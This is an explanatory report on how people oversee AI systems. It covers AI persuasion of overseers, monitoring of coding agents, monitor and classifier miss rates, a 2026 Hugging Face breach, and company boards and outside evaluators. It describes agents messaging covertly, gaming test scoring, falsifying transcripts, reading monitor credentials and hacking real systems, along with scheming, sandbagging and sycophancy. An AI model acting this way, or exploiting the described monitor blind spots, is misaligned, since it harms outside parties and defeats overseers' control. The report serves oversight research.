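Persuading a stranger about a policy is easier in several ways than persuading a trained overseer to approve a dangerous action. The overseer knows the AI might deceive them, can compare its claims with logs, and can delay the decision. They can also sometimes test whether a claim about a computer system is true, whereas political questions have no correct answer.

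Delay might help because persuasion fades. In the 2025 trial, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 trial, people who answered again five to ten months later had kept only 1.9 of the 12.9 points by which AI had moved them. If a conversation's effect on an overseer fades as fast as it did in the 2025 trial, waiting a month before an important decision would remove more than half of it. But the effect may fade because people drift back to their earlier opinions, and a guardian facing a new technical question may have no earlier opinion to return to. The AI could also raise the subject again during the wait.

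Simply making an AI larger may add little to its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adds about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about five points. But different training methods could add more, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold for a superhuman AI or for technical judgements.

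An AI could also try repeatedly to manipulate its guardian. Suppose a wary guardian approves a harmful request only 1% of the time. If the AI can try 100 times without consequences, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the AI, and exposure ends its attempts, its chance of ever succeeding is about 17%, even with no other limit on how often it tries. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the figure falls to about 5%. Keeping good records and investigating suspicious requests could therefore help protect a guardian who never becomes harder to persuade.

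Experts disagree about how well an AI could persuade overseers. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers about five fictional cases, such as a security analyst whom an AI persuades to ignore important alerts. The researchers estimated how much more likely the person would be to make the dangerous decision with a scheming AI than with an honest one. Their answers averaged roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. For a case in which an engineer accepts unsafe code, estimates ranged from under five points to over 30, partly because one researcher assumed that automated monitors would catch the problem. These are guesses from a very small group, but an AI agent has already pressured a software maintainer during a safety test.

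### A long relationship with one AI

A guardian might talk to the same AI every day for years, but most persuasion trials last less than an hour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a short version of such a relationship. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI usually argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

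When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate AI 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more careful only when they saw it fail.

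A guardian would often lack this kind of feedback, because some harms take years to appear and others stay hidden. A deceptive AI could be accurate about everything the guardian could check and mislead them only about the rest. In the first experiment, an AI that had been right four times in a row was still persuasive when it argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. In the fourth, a good record increased people's reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones. So a guardian's years of good experience with an AI could make a later deception more likely to succeed.

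Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with people at the expense of the truth, is a further risk. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that people who rate AI answers tend to prefer those that match their own beliefs, which teaches models to agree. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it became too flattering. A sycophantic AI can be dangerous without having any plan of its own. If its guardian believes that the system is safe, the AI may confirm that belief and leave out the evidence against it.

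Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the conversational approach most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. These associations don't prove cause and effect, but they suggest that a developer should choose a guardian partly for temperament and avoid anyone who is easily flattered.

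There is much less evidence on emotional attachment. Jones and colleagues suggest that it could make people more open to an AI's influence, but five short conversations with an unfamiliar system could hardly test that. In one fictional case in the survey by Levy and colleagues, a security engineer had bonded with an AI, and the experts disagreed about whether the bond would matter much. A developer could limit attachment by replacing the guardian regularly, but each new guardian would know less about how the AI normally behaves.

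### Protections that researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several measures that could protect an overseer, though mostly on members of the public and for other purposes. In the debate experiments, human judges usually did better when a second AI argued the other side, but discussing the debate in small groups didn't measurably help them. The table gives results from the persuasion trials.

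| Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the AI to short, slow messages | Opinions moved about 14 points | About 10 points |
| Replacing a conversation with GPT-4o by one written message | Opinions moved about 10 points | About 7 points |
| Telling people the right answer after each decision | People followed an inaccurate AI 48% of the time | 21% |

Feedback had a large effect, but giving it requires someone who knows the right answer. A developer could provide feedback by adding proposals that have known faults to the guardian's work and revealing the faults afterwards. But the guardian would be learning about planted faults, which might look very different from those a deceptive AI would choose.

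Limiting contact with the AI had a smaller effect, but it doesn't require an answer key. Restricting the AI to text isn't much protection, since it beat the experts using only text. Replacing the conversation with a single message, or slowing the AI down, reduced its effect on opinions by roughly 30%. But a guardian who only read reports couldn't question the AI, and in Recchia's experiment some people caught errors because the AI contradicted itself under questioning. Short written questions and answers, with time between them to check the records, might reduce the AI's influence while still letting the guardian question it, but nobody has tested this on overseers.

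Warnings seem to offer little protection so far. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research found no sign that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In Jones's first experiment, the consent form said that the study involved some deception, and the second experiment used the same procedure without feedback. People still followed inaccurate advice nearly half the time. But everyone saw that vague notice, so the study can't show whether it helped a little. A guardian could also receive much more specific training.

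Knowledge of the issue helped somewhat in the 2026 trial, where AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how well experts resist persuasion in general. Few of the participants were specialists, and even specialists would know less than a superhuman AI.

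A second AI could check the first one's claims, but it needs the evidence. When Levy and colleagues had AI judges look for manipulation in another AI's advice on factual questions, the judges generally found it if they could read the source documents and failed if they couldn't. An AI that controlled which documents a checker received could therefore defeat the check. Detectors that work on deliberately corrupted models may also fail on others. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at recognising a model trained to sabotage code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to be convincing during RLHF. Those models had the flawed training set-up, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

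### An experiment with a board

Levy and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had systematically studied how AI persuasion threatens human control. They tested their own method with AI models in every role and left human experiments for later. The closest test of a board is the group discussion that Carro and colleagues organised, but those groups had read arguments from both sides. A board that depended on one manipulative AI for its information might do much worse.

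An experiment could extend the design Levy and colleagues propose. They would give a person a decision too difficult to make alone, for example because it depends on more documents than anyone could read in the time available. One version of an AI would give honest advice, and another would argue for the wrong decision. To test boards, researchers could randomly assign qualified people to work alone or in groups of five. Some boards would rely on a single briefing from the AI, while on others each member would get different records or an independent investigator. Half the boards would vote privately before any discussion. The study would have to last several weeks, with mostly honest advice, so that people had time to come to trust the AI.

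Researchers would need to count the good proposals each board rejected as well as the harmful ones it approved, because a board that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly protected. They would also need to measure how hard the AI tried to manipulate the board. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, separately measures how often an AI uses manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change compared with those of a control group that reads fixed information cards.

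Such a study would be expensive. Suppose that lone guardians approve 50% of the harmful proposals and boards approve 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 170 independent decisions from guardians and another 170 from boards. If each five-member board made one decision, testing a single type of board would require 850 board members. Each board could judge several harmful proposals to save on recruitment, but its decisions would no longer be independent, and its members would become suspicious if bad proposals came too often.

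## How people supervise AI agents in practice

AI companies now keep detailed records of how people supervise agents at work. Most of these records concern programming. It accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on the service that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells to other software makers. Few of the people in the records are guardians in the full sense, because they aren't answerable to the public for a system. But they monitor and correct agents every day, and unlike participants in an experiment, they do it for months on work that matters to them.

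### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can let it act without asking, a setting called full auto-approve, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how both habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

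Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A less favorable explanation is that users get tired of approving requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this some support. It reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and that many develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

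The 93% acceptance rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still accept 99 of every 100 requests. We would need to know how often users accept the harmful requests to tell whether they are reviewing carefully or approving out of habit.

The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns that contain five actions each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns that contain 20. The experienced user interrupts more turns but interrupts less than half as often per action. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified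 the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

The experienced users may differ from the new ones in other ways. They probably attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the agent's work may also have quit before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably hadn't just stopped paying attention, since success rose so much, but this evidence is weaker because Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

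Both explanations are probably partly right. Experienced users seem to watch the general course of the work instead of each step. This is a sensible way to catch failures that are visible while the agent is running, but it would do little to catch the silent defects that most programmers missed in Dissanayake's coding study. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that people in other fields may be slower to adopt this approach. It would also fail against an AI that made its harmful actions look routine.

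On Anthropic's service for software makers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has thousands. The true figures may be lower, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The agents do some of the supervising themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Overman and Bayati's game also relies on the AI to decide when to ask, and their guarantee weakens as the AI's interests diverge from the human's.

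### Less than a second per agent

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites Anthropic's September post. One person who divided an eight-hour day equally among the agents would have 0.96 seconds for each. Giving each agent one minute a day would take 63 people working full time. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, an average of roughly 370 per second.

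Nobody at Anthropic tries to supervise all 30,000 agents this way. Many employees direct their own agents, and the company says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers also use coding agents throughout the day, often running several sessions at once. But a guardian responsible for the whole system would have to answer for every agent, and would have even less time for each as the number grew.

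A guardian could try to check only actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of agent actions on its service for software makers. If the same share applied to a billion decisions a month, the guardian would still have eight million to check.

### Code review at one company

Programmers had a system for checking one another's work before AI arrived. A programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this system at a medium-sized software company that set out to double its output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

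The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number was 3.1 times that of early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many changes to review, and the changes were longer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
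| Pull requests reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median length of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Because there were more reviewers, the total number of changes that got a written comment rose by half or more. But the number of changes tripled, so a much smaller share got one. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

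He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other work, so reviewers had not simply started approving them without scrutiny. But these measures would miss a defect that causes trouble a year later, or one that nobody traces to its source. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

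*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most code changes that a person wrote with an AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the existing code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

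A guardian under the same pressure as this company would have to choose between holding the AI to the speed of human review, which would lose much of its usefulness, and letting another AI do most of the reviewing. The company mostly chose the second. It measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not reflect the reduction in human review.

### AI monitors in place of human approvers

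Anthropic monitors its internal agents in two stages. One monitor screens every action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor examines the agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

One full-time guardian could spend 48 minutes on each of those 50 cases. The monitors make the job feasible in an ordinary working week, but they also determine which cases the guardian sees. If they ranked cases no better than chance and ten flagged transcripts a week contained a serious problem, the guardian would see a serious problem about once every four years. The monitors surely do better than that, but the guardian can't tell from the top 50 cases what they left out.

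The guardian could also read transcripts at random, but spot checks easily miss rare failures, just as they easily miss one harmful step in a long plan. After reading 300 random transcripts and finding nothing serious, the guardian still could not rule out a serious problem in 1% of all transcripts. At that rate, 1,000 of the flagged transcripts would have a serious problem each week.

In auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI classifier replaces the human who approves risky actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic doesn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. In tests, the classifier did worse on real cases when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. A human guardian could follow a similar rule and look at what an AI did before reading its explanation.

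The classifier checks actions in two passes. The first is quick and blocks readily, missing 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocking 8.5% of harmless ones. The second checks more carefully whatever the first blocked. An action is stopped only if both passes block it, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises missed dangers to 17%. A board that required two objections instead of one would have a similar effect.

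Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the classifier may do worse on dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

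In Anthropic's auto mode, a person steps in after the classifier has refused three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the session ends if no one is available. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but possibly worse for those who check each action carefully. The first group is probably much larger, given how people behave under a heavy workload.

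### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit security flaws, under weaker safeguards than its public products have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scoring.

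People noticed parts of this early. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
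|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed | The security team repaired it, and testing resumed |
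| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It contained the damage and announced the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the announcement | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found | It realised that its own agents were responsible |

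OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but didn't know they were attacking another company. Hugging Face knew about the attack, but didn't know whose agents they were and could protect only its own systems. The order to stop came about 54 days after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert.

The agents found security flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI's staff were partly outmatched. But people didn't need superhuman intelligence to understand the early warnings. One team had seen the message board, another group dealt with the outage, and nobody connected the two in time. A single guardian who received every such report might have done so, which is an argument for giving one person a view of the whole. However, the guardian could also have judged the June alert as the on-call staff did. An advisory board that met monthly would have been too slow for the final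 stage, since only five days separated the new message board of 8 July from the last day of the main attack.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of failure would test them harder.

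OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have stopped the test after the June alert, because nobody would have had to prove that it was dangerous. Even so, at their average rate in July, the agents would have exchanged nearly 300 messages and files in the half hour a person had to decide. OpenAI eventually wants monitors that can shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone.

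A monitor also has to be inaccessible to the agents. Axios reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

### Investigating agents with the help of agents

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 32 years to read them all.

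The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples, but understanding even a short passage often took a lot of context, and they had to defer substantially to the agents. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made that agent's behaviour look better than it was.

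The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running, so they were relying on a model to report on the misconduct of its own copies. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. Nobody had enough time, and the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI.

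The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified entries in around 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that these were meant to fool the automatic scoring, not people. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

Hugging Face also depended on AI when it was attacked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system first flagged the attack and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but they refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A guardian who relies on AI assistants should have one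 that no outside company can withdraw or block, and should test it before an emergency.

### Two other incidents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News's *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. OpenAI could have stopped the agent, but a guardian who learns of an action that late can only limit the damage and try to prevent a repetition.

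Business Standard's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July. An agent produced malicious code for a software project, and the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it.

The maintainer could prevent the harm by rejecting the code or not answering, because code enters a project only after somebody accepts it. OpenAI's staff lacked this advantage in the Medicare portal and Hugging Face incidents, where the agents acted first and people had to find out afterwards. Developers could require approval beforehand for more of an AI's work, especially work that affects outsiders. But the maintainer still had to recognise that something was wrong, and better-hidden code might have got through.

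### Failures that nobody noticed

These records include only incidents that somebody noticed, so they would miss an agent that broke into a system without leaving a trace or causing visible damage. They can show how supervision fails but not how often, and they probably overrepresent clumsy agents. A more capable AI might produce fewer known incidents because it behaved better or because it hid its behaviour better, and a guardian who only counted incidents could not tell which.

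Companies seem to find more failures when they have a reason to look. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of unexpected AI behaviour, starting with six cases, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These reports will be useful, but the developer decides what to look for and finds only what its monitors and staff can detect.

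Supervisors could estimate how many serious failures they miss by using a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two teams could search the same agent records separately. If one found 40 serious failures, the other found 30, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 (40 times 30, divided by 20). The teams would have found 50 between them, so both would have missed about ten. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If an AI could hide a failure from one team, it could probably hide it from the other, and the true number would then be higher.

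## What boards and outside reviewers have done

An outside body can look for failures that a developer has missed or would rather not report. Several AI companies have set up boards that could do this, and a few have let outsiders examine their work. All of these bodies oversaw companies, so their record is only indirect evidence of how a board would oversee one guardian. As far as anyone knows, none of them dealt with an AI that was trying to mislead them.

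### Four company boards

The table compares four bodies on what they could see, who appointed them, whether they could stop anything and what they did.

| Body | What it could see | Who appointed it | Could it stop anything? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Mostly what managers told it | Its own members | It could dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed him, and he returned within five days |
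| OpenAI's safety and security committee, from 2024 | Briefings on the safety of major models | OpenAI's board | It could delay a release | Its chair would not say in 2025 whether it had delayed any |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from 2023 | Advance notice of some major company decisions | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Only indirectly, by electing directors | Elected its first director in 2024 |
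| Google's external AI ethics council, 2019 | Questions that Google planned to put to it | Google | No | Nothing, because Google dissolved it after nine days |

OpenAI's board had the most power, because a nonprofit controlled the company and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered them jobs. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

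Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode didn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous AI. But a board that ordered the shutdown of a profitable AI could meet the same resistance OpenAI's board did, from people whose income depended on the AI.

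OpenAI set up its safety and security committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee is effective or approves everything, although the secrecy may protect sensitive information.

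Anthropic's trust works more slowly. Its trustees own no shares in the company and elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. This lets them change who runs Anthropic, which could matter a great deal over several years, but they can't halt a model themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this rule in case the trust worked badly, but shareholders could also use it against a trust that was doing its job.

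Google abandoned its council before it had met because of a dispute over its membership. More than 2,000 employees objected to one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can examine a developer's reasoning without sitting on its board. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Six outsiders examined it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what they found.

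DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them. If both claims are right, the model could not do severe harm by scheming, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove anything about its goals.

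The reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then each checked the logic of half the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also looked for ways the model could cause harm and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

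Parts of the case were hard to assess because DeepMind had left key terms undefined. It hadn't specified how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

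The evidence was weaker than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two counted weakly against it. A model could also fail such tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this but didn't rule it out.

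Barrett and colleagues doubt that tests of behaviour alone could ever be enough. For systems that can cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent tests without a failure, even under ideal conditions.

### The assumption about human oversight

DeepMind argues that if employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Its diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage claiming that oversight of employees had worked in the past against all but the most skilled. They concluded that the effectiveness of human oversight was "asserted, not demonstrated".

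Two software failures caused large losses without anyone using stealth, because in each case ordinary checks failed to catch one bad change. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

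The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike case alone refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But both cases were accidents, so they don't show how often oversight would stop somebody who meant to do harm. The reviewers also mention a case closer to scheming, in which ordinary oversight failed too. The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid his positions from his supervisors.

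Barrett and colleagues add that an AI is harder to oversee than an employee because it can work faster and produce more than people can review, and because many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. An AI that helps write the monitoring software could also weaken the oversight of later models.

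The safety case didn't specify who would review the AI's work, who could approve it, how quickly anyone could step in, or how to shut the system down. Anyone appointing a guardian would have to settle the same points and then test whether the arrangements worked.

The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, but DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the 20 logical weaknesses that the reviewers list, including that an AI might act too fast for its overseers. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither measured the remaining risks nor explained why it found them acceptable.

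The review had no power over the model, and the reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The review also came late, in April 2026. DeepMind had published the case in May 2025 and expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. Six people working full-time could have put in the same hours in about 13 working days. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, which a board with the power to delay a release could insist on.

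### Evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems, and so doesn't have to rely on published papers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company admit a team of them. They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. His reasons included the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

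Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to the company. Nolan (2026) describes this access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, called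 for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is building three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Freedom to publish | First evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
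| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

METR's freedom to publish is the most important part of the arrangement. Anthropic can't veto its findings and can remove only information in narrow categories defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse redactions, although readers would have to trust METR about what they couldn't see.

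Customer data, legally protected communications and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits to the six evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when an evaluation needs them. It requires that evaluators neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. The six work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But Anthropic chose its own evaluator, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence.

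Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, which work from procedures established over decades.

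Anthropic's research platform has about 30,000 agents, so each evaluator would have 5,000 to follow. The evaluators can't watch them all, but they could test whether Anthropic's monitors catch planted faults and ask why staff dismissed an alert. They would probably still need AI to read most of the records, as METR's investigators did after the breach, so they could miss whatever that AI missed.

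Under the announced terms, METR can only publish and can't halt training or a release. Publishing may be enough when a company cares about its reputation and the danger develops over months, but it would come too late to stop an agent that could do serious damage in an afternoon.

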